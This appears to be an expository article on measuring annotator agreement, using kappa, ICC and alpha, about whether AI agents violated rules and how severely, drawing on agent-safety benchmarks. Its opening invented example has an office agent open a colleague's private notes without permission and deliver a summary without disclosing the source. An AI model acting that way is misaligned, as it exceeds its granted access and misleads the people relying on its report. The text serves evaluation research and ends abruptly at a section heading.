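# Annotator agreement on whether a violation occurred and on how severe it was

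## Judging whether a violation occurred and judging how bad it was

Researchers who test AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by operating software) need annotators to read and judge what an agent did. Annotators may be people or other language models, and they often decide whether the agent broke a rule and, if so, how bad the breach was. Annotator agreement is the extent to which separate annotators give the same answers about the same behaviour. It is the usual check on whether a label reflects the behaviour or mostly reflects the annotator who assigned it.

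In an invented example, an office agent has to compile a quarterly sales summary, but one regional figure is missing from the shared folder. The agent searches the file server, opens a colleague's private notes, copies the number and delivers the summary without saying where the number came from. Two annotators read the record and both call it a violation, since nobody had allowed the agent to open private files. On a severity scale from 1 (minor) to 3 (serious), one gives it a 1 because the agent took a single number that the colleague would have handed over anyway. The other gives it a 3 because the agent went through private notes and then kept quiet about it. They agree that a violation occurred, but their severity ratings are at opposite ends of the scale.

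### The record and the two labels

The annotators read a trajectory, the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and their results in one episode. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, formally defines a trajectory as an ordered sequence of events, each a user's query, a call to a software tool, the result of that call, or a reply from the agent. Observations of the system, such as changed files and network traffic, accompany each tool call. They matter because a reply can look innocent by itself, as in the invented case, where the finished summary contains nothing wrong.

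A presence label is a yes/no judgment of whether a violation occurred. It often covers the whole trajectory. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), a trajectory is unsafe if at least one executed action violates a safety criterion, so a trajectory with one bad step gets the same label as a trajectory with twenty.

Even a yes/no label needs a rule about what counts as a violation. That study excludes actions that the agent only proposed or that were blocked. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the scope they have been given, counts a tool call that crosses the boundary as a violation even when the target returns an error, but does not count merely thinking about crossing it. If the file server had refused to open the colleague's notes, the attempt would be a violation under the ScopeBench rule and quite possibly not under the other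 study's. Annotators with no shared rule about attempts could disagree about whether a violation occurred, however carefully they read.

A severity grade is a judgment of how bad a violation was, on an ordered scale. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) introduced 25 text adventure games in which each wrong act has a degree of 1, 2 or 3. Theft is a 2 and attempted theft is a 1, so a failed attempt gets a lower grade but still counts as a violation. A 3 is worse than a 2 and a 2 is worse than a 1, but the two steps aren't necessarily the same size. Some scales also include a 0 for "no violation", which matters a good deal when measuring agreement.

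### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which annotators give the same answer. It is misleading when violations are rare, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree, even if they never flag the same violations.

The statistician Martin Bland gives an artificial example in *Measurement in Health and Disease*. Observer A answers "yes" to 20 items out of 100. Observer B also answers "yes" to 20, and 10 of those are the same items. Observer C answers "no" to everything. B and C each agree with A on 80 items, even though C could have given the same answers without looking at the items.

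Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that two annotators' label frequencies would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A and B each say "yes" a fifth of the time. If their answers were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of items. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.37. For A and C, the expected agreement is 80%, the same as their actual agreement, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

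Real agent runs show the same trap. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, had two people label 30 runs from ClawsBench, a set of office tasks in simulated workplace services, and then settle their differences. The team compared the settled labels with the majority vote of three language models. The published counts are enough to rebuild the table:

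| | Models: violation | Models: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: violation** | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **People: no violation** | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| **Total** | 3 | 27 | 30 |

The models and the people agreed on 24 of 30 runs, or 80%. Agreement expected by chance is (5/30 × 3/30) + (25/30 × 27/30), or about 77%, so kappa is 0.14. Marking all 30 runs "no violation" without reading them would have matched the people on 25, one more than the models did. Before their discussion, the two people had agreed on 27 runs, with a kappa of 0.52. These figures are also fragile, since kappa would have risen from 0.14 to about 0.35 if the models had caught one more of the five violations.

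Kappa depends heavily on prevalence, the share of items that are violations. Bland derives the relation for annotators who are right with the same probability on every item, which he admits is a very strong assumption. If that probability stays at 90%, two annotators agree on 82% of items whatever the prevalence, but their kappa is 0.64 when half the items are violations, 0.39 when a tenth are, and 0.25 when a twentieth are.

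Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In one table in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, kappa is negative even though observed agreement is high. The paradox appears when a label is either very rare or very common, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* adds that a single evaluator who leans towards one answer can also cause it. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, points to Gwet's AC1 as an alternative, which estimates chance agreement differently and tends to be steadier when one label dominates.

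This is a practical problem for agents because prevalence varies widely between tests. In Hua and colleagues' data, the models' majority vote was that violations occurred in 8 of 60 runs on ClawsBench, and in 151 of 163 runs by one model on τ³-bench, a customer-service test. Kappas from the two tests are hard to compare unless prevalence is reported with them. The same caution applies when comparing kappas for presence and severity, since "yes" and "no" rarely occur in the same proportions as the severity grades.

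### Three comparisons that often pass for one

"Annotators agree less about severity than about presence" can mean at least three different things, and the same data can give different answers.

If a scale includes zero, a researcher can calculate agreement both on zero versus all other grades and on the full scale. The annotators in *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) graded contradictions between reviews of scientific papers from 0 to 3. They agreed more on whether a contradiction was present (kappa 0.81 for zero against the rest) than on the full scale (0.64). When each of the other grades was compared with all the rest, kappa was 0.47 for the mildest contradictions, 0.63 for the middle grade and 0.72 for the strongest, so much of the disagreement involved mild cases.

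Full-scale agreement combines presence and severity, though, so it can hide a difference between agreement on the two as well as reveal one. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026), three language models checked 1,200 answers to patients' questions for six kinds of risky language, marking whether each was present and how severe it was from 0 to 5. The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works with any number of annotators. For dosage instructions, alpha was 0.702 for presence and 0.708 for severity. For overconfident claims, it was 0.269 and 0.305. The two alphas were just as close in the other four categories.

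These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that severity is no harder to agree on. The severity scale starts at zero and the figures cover all 1,200 answers, so whenever all three models found no violation, they also counted as agreeing on severity. Doshi takes the overconfidence result to suggest that the models broadly agree on severity once they agree that an overconfident claim is present. That may be true, but showing it would require a figure for those cases alone.

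**Presence against severity among agreed violations.** This comparison leaves out the zeros and measures agreement on severity only over items that annotators called violations. It fits the two readers in the private-file case and is probably what most people have in mind. The same annotators must make both judgments. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) collected such pairs from five annotators for each of 210 moments in the Jiminy Cricket games.

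Measuring agreement on severity alone also requires a rule for which items to include, and that rule can change the result considerably. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 106,618 Instagram comments, each rated by five crowd workers as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. Across all the comments and all four levels, ordinal alpha (the version of alpha that uses the order of the grades) was 0.32. The team then kept the 9,553 comments that at least three workers had called cyberbullying and on which one severity level had the most votes. For those comments, alpha was 0.19 when only the three severity levels were counted and 0.09 when the "not cyberbullying" votes were included.

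The three alphas come from the same workers and the same votes, but the largest is more than three times the smallest. All three indicate poor agreement, and all five workers chose the same severity level on only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments. None of the alphas measures presence alone, so it remains unclear how much worse agreement is on severity than on presence.

**A graded rating compared with its yes/no version.** Cutting a graded scale at one point turns it into a yes/no rating. Bland gives an example in which a health visitor and a family doctor each rated the physical health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Kappa was 0.13 for the four grades. Merging "poor" with "fair" raised it to 0.19, and merging "good" with "excellent" as well raised it to 0.31. Disagreements on an ordered scale tend to be between neighbouring grades, so merging neighbouring grades turns some disagreements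 into agreement. Merging can also lower kappa. In another of Bland's examples, combining "no" with "don't know" raised raw agreement from 73% to 78% but lowered kappa from 0.41 to 0.39.

Most disagreements can be near misses, where two raters differ by one point. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear), trained raters gave the same severity on a four-point scale 53–55% of the time. They came within one point 91.9% of the time on sycophancy and 95.3% on the study's second score. These percentages also need a correction for chance, because two people choosing evenly at random among four grades would land within one point 62.5% of the time. Weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation, like ordinal alpha, treat a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one.

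Reducing a severity rating to yes or no can also give a different result from asking directly whether a violation occurred. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, had four language models grade agent runs from 0 to 5 and counted runs graded 3 or above as misaligned. Grade 2 covers negligence, including small privacy leaks, so a grader asked only whether a rule was broken could well answer "yes" for some runs below that threshold.

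### Counting violations or adding up grades

The choice of label affects what researchers can safely report about an agent. Suppose the two annotators of the private-file case then read ten trajectories and agree that each contains one violation, but one grades every violation 1 and the other grades every violation 3. Both count ten violations, but their severity totals are 10 and 30. Disagreement about severity affects only the total, while disagreement about whether a violation occurred would affect the count as well. Jiminy Cricket is one of the benchmarks that add up severity grades.

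A second weakness of summing grades is that it treats three grade-1 acts as equal to one grade-3 act, which an ordered scale doesn't justify. Doshi therefore takes the highest grade in each answer, reasoning that severity is "ordinal, not additive". This fixes the arithmetic, but two judges who disagree about how severe the worst act is will still report different maximums.

Li and colleagues report both a rate of misaligned runs and an average severity, and the two measures rank models differently. Of the 12 models they tested, Llama-4-Maverick had the second-lowest rate, 16.2%, but the third-highest average severity, 1.68. GPT-5.5 had a higher rate, 21.2%, but an average severity of only 0.71. Most of the gap in severity comes from runs that weren't counted as misaligned. Llama's would have to average about 1 even if every misaligned run had scored a 5, while GPT-5.5's can average no more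 than about 0.1. Which model looks safer therefore depends on how much weight these low grades deserve, which in turn depends on whether judges can be trusted to assign them consistently.

The team treats the rate as its main result partly because it should not change much when judges use the scale slightly differently. That is reasonable, but the rate depends on a threshold, and judges can disagree about which runs cross it. When GPT-5.5 judged other models' runs, its average grade was 1.66, against 1.35 from the other three judges, and its misalignment rate was 37.2%, against their 33.2%. Grok-4.20's average as judge differed less from the other judges' than its rate did: its average was 1.28 against their 1.25, while its rate was 33.4% against their 29.8%.

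### The claim to be tested

Severity is commonly considered harder to agree on than whether a violation occurred. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle disability, is a typical recent statement of this view. Its annotators reached an alpha of 0.632 on whether prompts were harmful and between 0.43 and 0.56 on their severity, which the study calls consistent with "recognized difficulty in calibrating ordinal judgments".

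In the same study, annotators' median harmfulness ratings ran from 2 to 4, so harmfulness seems to have been a graded rating itself. When annotators labelled the models' responses as harmful or safe, kappa averaged 0.31, lower than every severity figure for prompts. The items and the statistic are different, so this result doesn't refute the common view, but it hardly supports it either.

A testable version of the claim is that when the same annotators judge the same trajectories, they agree less about how severe a violation was than about whether one occurred. A test would need comparable measures of agreement and would need to state which of the three comparisons it uses, since the claim could be true of one and false of another.

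## How agreement on graded scales is calculated

Unlike yes/no labels, grades on a scale from 0 to 3 can differ by one, two or three points, so calculating agreement requires a rule for how much more a large disagreement counts than a small one. Unweighted Cohen's kappa counts a 1 against a 3 the same as a 1 against a 2. Weighted kappa, the intraclass correlation and ordinal alpha each weight the size of a disagreement differently. The choice among them can change the result by more than the difference a study is trying to detect between agreement on presence and agreement on severity.

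### One hundred trajectories, graded twice

In an invented data set, annotators A and B independently grade the same 100 trajectories from 0 (no violation) to 3 (serious):

| | B: 0 | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 0** | 60 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 66 |
| **A: 1** | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| **A: 2** | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| **A: 3** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | 65 | 15 | 13 | 7 | 100 |

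The two annotators give the same grade on 74 trajectories. Their grades differ by one on 23 and by two on 3, and no trajectory gets a 0 from one annotator and a 3 from the other.

Agreement on whether a violation occurred is calculated by counting a score of 0 as no violation and a score of 1 or higher as a violation. A and B both see a violation in 29 trajectories and both see none in 60, so they agree on 89% of trajectories. They would agree on 54.8% by chance (0.66 × 0.65 + 0.34 × 0.35). Kappa is therefore (0.89 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548) = 0.76.

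On all four grades, the two annotators agree exactly 74% of the time, against 47.3% expected by chance, so unweighted kappa is 0.51. Unweighted kappa counts every disagreement as complete, even though 23 of their 26 disagreements are by a single grade. The 0.51 therefore makes them appear to agree much less on the full scale than on whether a violation occurred.

### Weighted kappa

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended the statistic to give partial credit for near misses. The general form compares the disagreement that annotators show with the disagreement that chance would produce, after multiplying each by a weight that grows with distance. Van Oest (2023), in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*, writes the common versions as one formula:

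κ = 1 − (Σ d^γ × O_d) / (Σ d^γ × E_d)

Here d is the number of grades between two ratings, O_d is the share of items on which the annotators are d grades apart, and E_d is the share expected by chance from how often each annotator uses each grade. The power γ sets the weights. A two-grade gap counts twice as much as a one-grade gap with linear weights (γ = 1) and four times as much with quadratic weights (γ = 2). As γ approaches 0, all disagreements count equally and the formula reduces to unweighted kappa.

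For the 100 trajectories, the formula needs only these figures:

| Grades apart | Observed | Expected by chance | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 25.9% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 3% | 18.9% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0% | 7.9% | 0 |

With linear weights, observed disagreement is 0.23 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.29 and expected disagreement is 0.259 + 2 × 0.189 + 3 × 0.079 = 0.873, so kappa is 1 − 0.29/0.873, or 0.67. With quadratic weights, observed disagreement is 0.35 and expected disagreement is 1.723, so kappa is 0.80.

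The kappa for whether a violation occurred was 0.76. Using the same 200 ratings, a team could correctly report lower agreement than this on the graded scale if it used linear weights, or higher agreement if it used quadratic weights.

The last column of the table shows why kappa rises with γ. Van Oest differentiates the formula and finds that whether kappa rises or falls depends on the ratio of observed to expected disagreement at each distance. If that ratio mostly falls as the distance grows, a higher γ gives a higher kappa, because it shifts the weight towards wide disagreements, which are rare compared with chance. Annotators with any shared sense of severity will usually produce this pattern. Van Oest cites an earlier comparison of 20 published tables, in which quadratic weights gave a higher kappa than linear weights in 19. Cubic weights, which nobody seems to use, would raise the kappa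 for A and B further, to 0.88.

Linear weights have an interpretation that bears directly on presence and severity. A scale with four grades has three places to cut it in two, and each cut yields an ordinary yes/no kappa. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, building on work by Vanbelle and Albert, proves that the linear figure is an average of those kappas, each weighted by one minus its expected agreement. For A and B:

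| Cut | Kappa | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 against 1–3 (presence) | 0.76 | 0.452 |
| 0–1 against 2–3 | 0.61 | 0.308 |
| 0–2 against 3 | 0.47 | 0.113 |
| **Weighted average** | **0.67** | |

A linearly weighted kappa falls below the presence kappa exactly when annotators agree less, on average, at the higher cuts than at the lowest one. But the weighted kappa is an average that includes the presence cut, which carries just over half the weight here. A full-scale linear kappa is therefore a diluted measure of agreement on severity, and the separate kappas are more informative than their average.

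The same can happen with real data. Warrens analyzes 118 slides of cervical tissue that two pathologists graded on five levels, from negative to invasive carcinoma. Kappa was 0.78 when the grades were split into negative and everything else, and 0.66, 0.46 and 0.66 when they were split at the three higher points. Together these give a linearly weighted kappa of 0.65. The quadratically weighted kappa, calculated from the proportions in the paper, is 0.78. The pathologists therefore agreed clearly less on the grade than on whether anything was wrong if the weights are linear, but equally well on both if the weights are quadratic.

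Researchers have disagreed for decades about which weights are right. Quadratic weights have the better-known interpretation, because they make kappa closely related to the intraclass correlation. They treat small errors leniently, which suits cases where only large errors do damage. On a scale from 0 to 3, they give a one-grade miss 89% of the credit for an exact match, while linear weights give it 67%. Critics have objected that quadratic weights make kappa depend on how many grades the scale has, and that they push it towards measuring association (whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together) rather than agreement.

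Van Oest warns that researchers can abuse lenient weights to obtain artificially high scores, and advises choosing the weights before collecting data, based on the consequences of a disagreement. In agent evaluations, those consequences depend on how the grades are used. If a developer holds back a model whenever it commits a grade-3 violation, disagreements between a 2 and a 3 matter most, and it is hard to defend giving them 89% credit, as quadratic weights do. If the developer only averages the grades over hundreds of runs, disagreements of one grade matter much less and quadratic weights are reasonable.

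Weighted kappa also rests on assumptions that severity scales may not meet. The usual weights treat the grades as equally spaced, so the step from "no violation" to "minor" counts as much as the step from "moderate" to "serious". Few people would agree with that, since the first step decides whether the agent did anything wrong at all. Cohen's version requires the same two annotators to grade every item. If both grade every item "no violation", for example, expected disagreement is zero and kappa is undefined, even if they are right.

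### The intraclass correlation

Researchers customarily use kappa for ordered categories and the intraclass correlation (ICC) for numerical scales (Warrens, 2014). A severity grade from 0 to 3 resembles both, and some studies report kappa while others report the ICC.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items, meaning that some violations are worse than others. The rest of the variation arises because some annotators are stricter than others, and because annotators judge particular items differently or make errors. *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) defines the ICC more exactly as the correlation between two measurements of the same item, and sets out six versions. Shrout and Fleiss complain that many researchers do not know the versions differ, and that those who do often fail to report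 which one they used.

Three decisions determine which version to use. The first concerns the study's design. If each item had its own set of annotators, as often happens with crowdworkers, the one-way model applies because nobody can separate an annotator's strictness from error. If the same annotators rated every item, the two-way model can estimate each annotator's strictness.

With a two-way design, the researcher chooses whether differences in the annotators' strictness count as disagreement. The absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) counts them, while the consistency form measures only whether the annotators' grades rise and fall together. The ICC can describe the reliability of one annotator's ratings or of the average rating of several.

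The formulas use mean squares, the standard measures of spread in an analysis of variance. With n items and k annotators, BMS is the mean square between items, JMS the mean square between annotators, and EMS the residual that remains after removing both. WMS is the mean square within items, which lumps strictness together with the residual. For a single rating:

- One-way: (BMS − WMS) / (BMS + (k − 1) × WMS)
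- Two-way, absolute agreement: (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1) × EMS + k × (JMS − EMS)/n)
- Two-way, consistency: (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1) × EMS)

The absolute-agreement formula differs from the consistency formula by one term in the denominator, which grows as the annotators' averages move apart.

Shrout and Fleiss apply all six versions to a small table in which four judges rate six targets. The judges' averages differ widely (BMS is 11.24, JMS 32.49, EMS 1.02 and WMS 6.26), and so do the results:

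| | One judge's rating | Average of four judges |
|---|---|---|
| **One-way** | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| **Two-way, absolute agreement** | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| **Two-way, consistency** | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The same 24 ratings can give an ICC of 0.17 or 0.91, depending on which of the six versions is used. The two one-way versions are wrong when the same judges rated everything, and on such data they give values that are too low on average. The other four are all legitimate, but they answer different questions.

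#### An annotator who is always one grade stricter

Two annotators can differ only in strictness, a steady tendency to grade higher or lower than others do. For example, on a five-point severity scale, annotator A might grade four violations 1, 2, 3 and 4, while annotator B grades them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the violations in the same order and put the same distances between them, but B's grade is always one higher.

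| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, average of both | 0.87 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, one rating | 0.77 |
| ICC, one-way, one rating | 0.74 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.71 |
| Linear kappa | 0.33 |
| Unweighted kappa | −0.23 |
| Exact matches | 0 of 4 |

Two annotators can be perfectly consistent without ever giving the same grade. Even the absolute agreement of 0.77 seems high for two people who did not match on a single item. It stays high because the grades vary more between violations than between annotators.

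Whether a difference in strictness should count as disagreement depends on how a study assigns its annotators. If B alone grades every agent, B's extra grade raises all the averages equally and doesn't affect the comparison between agents. If A grades one company's agent and B grades another's, B's strictness alone will make the second agent look a full grade worse. Strictness also affects counts that use a fixed cut-off. If a report counts every violation graded 4 or higher as serious, A finds one and B finds two.

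John Bartko argued in 1976 that consistency among raters should never be called reliability, and James Algina objected two years later. Shrout and Fleiss also consider Bartko's blanket rule unwarranted and sometimes misleading. Their counterexample is a study in which one judge, or one fixed panel, does all the rating and the researcher only wants to correlate the ratings with something else. Adding a constant to every rating doesn't change a correlation, so a judge's constant strictness doesn't affect the result. This reasoning is sound for that purpose, but reports on agents usually attach a meaning to each grade ("3 = serious harm") and publish averages or counts. Shifted grades would make those results wrong, so absolute agreement is the appropriate version for them.

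#### Single and averaged ratings

The averaged ICC estimates how reproducible the average grade would be if a similar panel graded the items again, which is not what most readers want to know. It is always higher than the single-rating ICC when the single-rating ICC is positive. For the 100 trajectories, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.80 for one annotator's grade and 0.89 for the average of both.

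A study that uses a panel average as its final severity score has good reason to report the averaged ICC. That figure cannot show that individual annotators agree, because averaging over enough people raises the ICC even when individual agreement is weak. In Shrout and Fleiss's table, the same ratings give an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.29 for one judge and 0.62 for the average of four. Comparing a yes/no kappa, which describes pairs of individual annotators, with an averaged ICC for severity therefore inflates agreement on severity relative to agreement on whether a violation occurred.

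Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong extended the scheme to ten forms in 1996. In Shrout and Fleiss's numbering, ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement for annotators drawn at random from a larger pool, and ICC(3,1) measures consistency for a fixed set of annotators. These pairings aren't necessary, since someone might want to know whether two particular annotators agree absolutely. McGraw and Wong name the forms by what they measure, with ICC(A,1) for absolute agreement and ICC(C,1) for consistency. Both notations remain in use, and readers of a paper that gives neither have to guess which form was used.

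The models behind the ICC treat the grades as numbers with equal steps and assume that item effects and errors are normally distributed. Scores on a four-grade scale where two thirds of items score 0 are far from normal. The ICC still describes such data reasonably well, but the textbook confidence intervals depend on normality and are less reliable.

### Why quadratic kappa and the ICC nearly coincide

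Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that kappa with quadratic weights is almost the same thing as an ICC. The reason is visible once both are in terms of averages and variances. For two annotators, let s_A² and s_B² be the variances of their grades, s_AB the covariance (how far the grades move together), m the difference between their average grades, and s_D² the variance of the item-by-item differences. Then:

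quadratic κ = 2s_AB / (s_A² + s_B² + m² × n/(n − 1))

absolute-agreement ICC = 2s_AB / (s_A² + s_B² + m² − s_D²/n)

Variance is calculated from squared distances, so squared disagreement between grades can be split into the same components that the analysis of variance uses. Quadratic kappa and the ICC differ only in how they handle the gap in strictness between annotators, and that difference shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. On the 100 trajectories, quadratic kappa is 0.797 and the ICC is 0.799. On the four violations that A and B graded a step apart, they are 0.71 and 0.77, which are further apart because there are so few items.

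Strictness affects both measures through m². If two annotators have the same average grade and the same variance, both measures equal or nearly equal the ordinary correlation coefficient. The complaint that quadratic kappa behaves like a measure of association is based on this result.

Every disagreement on a yes/no label is one step wide, so the choice of weights has no effect. Blackman and Koval (1993) show that Cohen's kappa for two categories can be read as an ICC. Kappa for presence is therefore comparable, at least arithmetically, with an absolute-agreement, single-rating ICC for severity. If a study reports unweighted kappa for severity instead, it is comparing an ICC with a stricter measure.

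### Krippendorff's alpha for ordered grades

Klaus Krippendorff's alpha has the same outline as weighted kappa:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated with missing ratings, so it is convenient when a rotating group of people labels a large set of trajectories. It calculates expected disagreement from everyone's pooled ratings, which treats the annotators as interchangeable, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own distribution of ratings. With two annotators, unordered labels and no missing data, the two measures are very close but not identical, although James describes them as mathematically equivalent. For the 100 trajectories, unordered alpha is 0.509 and unweighted kappa is 0.506. The difference grows when one annotator is much stricter than the other.

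The ordinal form differs from weighted kappa in its distance function. It doesn't assume that the grades are equally spaced. It takes the distance between two grades from how many ratings lie between them:

distance(c, k) = half the ratings at grade c + all ratings at the grades in between + half the ratings at grade k

It then squares that distance. Annotators A and B together gave 131 ratings of 0, 31 of 1, 26 of 2 and 12 of 3. The distance is therefore (131 + 31)/2 = 81 from 0 to 1, 28.5 from 1 to 2, and 19 from 2 to 3. The distance between non-adjacent ratings is the sum of the steps between them, so 0 to 2 is 81 + 28.5 = 109.5.

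Squaring the distances and averaging over the 100 trajectories gives an observed disagreement of 944. Randomly pairing the 200 pooled ratings would give an expected disagreement of 4,776. Alpha is 1 − 944/4,776, or 0.80.

That equals the quadratic kappa to two decimal places, but the two weight disagreements very differently. Under the ordinal distance, a 0 against a 1 counts about 18 times as much as a 2 against a 3, because the squared distances are 81² and 19². In 11 trajectories, A and B disagree about whether there was a violation, and in another 15 they disagree only about its grade. Those 11 account for 88% of the observed disagreement in ordinal alpha and 49% in quadratic kappa.

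When many ratings on a severity scale are zero (no violation), ordinal alpha largely measures agreement on whether a violation occurred, even if it is reported as "severity agreement". This applies to the full-scale alpha that Bisharat and colleagues calculated for Instagram comments, since most of those comments had a majority of "not cyberbullying" votes.

A rank-based distance may suit anyone who mainly wants to rank trajectories from best to worst. If annotators use grade 0 very often and grades 2 and 3 very rarely, confusing 2 with 3 moves an item past few others in the ranking, while confusing 0 with 1 moves it past many. This can be a serious flaw when measuring severity, because the rarest grades often mark the violations with the gravest consequences, and a rank-based distance counts confusion among those grades as almost no disagreement.

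The distances also depend on how often each grade is used. If A and B had used all four grades equally often, a 2 against a 3 would have counted as much as a 0 against a 1. Two studies can therefore use the same written scale, find the same pattern of near misses, and get different ordinal alphas because their agents committed violations at different rates. An interval version of alpha avoids this by treating the steps between grades as equal, the same assumption that weighted kappa makes. For the 100 trajectories it is also 0.80, so a value reported only as "Krippendorff's alpha" could be 0.51 or 0.80, depending on the distance function.

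### Gwet's AC2

Kilem Gwet's AC2 is the ordered version of AC1, the alternative to kappa that works better when one label dominates. It keeps the agreement weights but estimates chance agreement differently. If there are K grades and p is the share of all ratings at each grade, AC1 estimates chance agreement as the sum of p × (1 − p) over the grades, divided by K − 1. AC2 multiplies this by the sum of the weights in every cell of the table and divides by K. This estimate falls as the grades' frequencies become more unequal, whereas kappa's estimate rises.

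The effect on A and B's figures is large:

| | Presence | Full scale, unweighted | Full scale, linear | Full scale, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kappa** | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| **Gwet's AC1/AC2** | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

With Gwet's coefficients, linear weights are enough to put the full-scale figure above the presence figure. But because these coefficients stay steady on skewed data, they can be high even when annotators never agree on the rare label. Suppose two annotators each flag 5 trajectories out of 100 and never flag the same one. They agree on 90%, all of it on trajectories that neither flagged. Kappa is −0.05 and AC1 is 0.89. Kappa is the better measure for a study of violations, because the rare label is the one being studied. AC2 is most useful when reported next to a kappa or alpha, so that readers can see from a wide gap between the two that one grade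 dominates the data.

### "Moderate", "substantial" and other verbal bands

Researchers often describe their coefficient with an adjective, usually taken from a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. On that scale, 0 to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduced the labels because they needed them for an example, and offered no evidence for the boundaries.

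Other authors have set different cutoffs. The two annotators whose ratings never matched had an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.77, which would be "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, "excellent" under Domenic Cicchetti's 1994 guidelines, and "good" under Terry Koo and Mae Li's 2016 guidelines. Krippendorff's customary rule for alpha requires at least 0.80 and allows only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, so a value of 0.77 would fall short.

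Some of this variety reflects different statistics, and James notes that psychometric and medical researchers hold the ICC to stricter standards than kappa. This does not justify different standards for quadratic kappa, which is nearly an ICC. A value of 0.70 is "substantial" if reported as a kappa but "moderate" under Koo and Li's scheme if reported as an ICC.

The bands also don't adjust for how the figure was calculated or how many labels there were. A and B's agreement on the full scale is "moderate" without weights, "substantial" with linear weights and "almost perfect" by AC2 with quadratic weights. Two annotators who are each right 85% of the time, with all labels equally common and errors spread evenly, will have an unweighted kappa of 0.49 ("moderate") with two labels and 0.66 ("substantial") with five.

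Rough verbal labels for ranges of kappa are still useful, because they help a reader new to kappa see that 0.2 is bad and 0.9 is good. They become a problem when they replace the number, or when a study treats its annotations as validated because its kappa reached the lower edge of a band. James describes a 2021 proposal by Wong and colleagues to drop universal cut-offs and compare a study's agreement with what a replication of the same task achieves. This takes more work, since somebody has to run the annotation again, but the standard comes from the same task. Anyone who grades severity on a scale with a zero can make an easier comparison, with the presence kappa from the same table.

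### What a report has to state

Authors often leave out details needed to interpret their agreement figures. According to *Intraclass correlation coefficients* (2017), a guide for health researchers, many studies say too little about which ICC they used. James cites a survey of 591 language datasets that found inconsistent quality control and many kappas reported without accounting for label imbalance, sample size or annotators' expertise.

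Readers need more than the name of the statistic to interpret agreement on a graded scale. They need the weights for weighted kappa and the distance function for alpha. For an ICC, they need to know the model, whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, and whether it applies to one annotator's grades or to an average across annotators. They also need to know how many items and annotators there were, whether every annotator graded every item, whether the annotators worked independently, and whether the figure is from before or after they discussed their differences. For severity, readers must also know whether the scale included a zero and whether the calculation covered all items or only those judged to be violations.

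A report of kappa should also include a confidence interval. Early formulas for the standard error of kappa were wrong, and mostly made the intervals too wide. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, by Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, corrected them. For A and B, the corrected formulas give a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.89 for the presence kappa of 0.76, and 0.70 to 0.89 for the quadratic kappa of 0.80. Intervals this wide suggest that 100 trajectories are too few to estimate either kappa precisely. Comparing the two intervals isn't a proper test of the difference between the kappas, because both come from the same trajectories. A better method is to draw new samples of 100 from the trajectories many times, allowing repeats, and calculate both kappas and the difference between them each time.

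For two annotators, the most useful thing to publish is the table of their grades. A four-by-four table takes up less space than a paragraph defending a choice of weights, and readers can use it to calculate nearly every disputed figure, including agreement at each cut and the direction in which the annotators differ. With more annotators or missing ratings, a file listing who gave which grade to which trajectory serves the same purpose.

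## Why agreement figures for presence and severity can differ

A study may report a kappa of 0.76 for whether violations occurred and 0.45 for how severe they were. The gap can mean that its annotators agree on what breaks a rule but not on how bad a breach is. It can also arise without that difference, because the two figures are calculated from different trajectories, with different numbers of labels and different base rates. A simple model of how annotators choose a grade helps to tell these explanations apart.

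### Sensing badness and cutting it into grades

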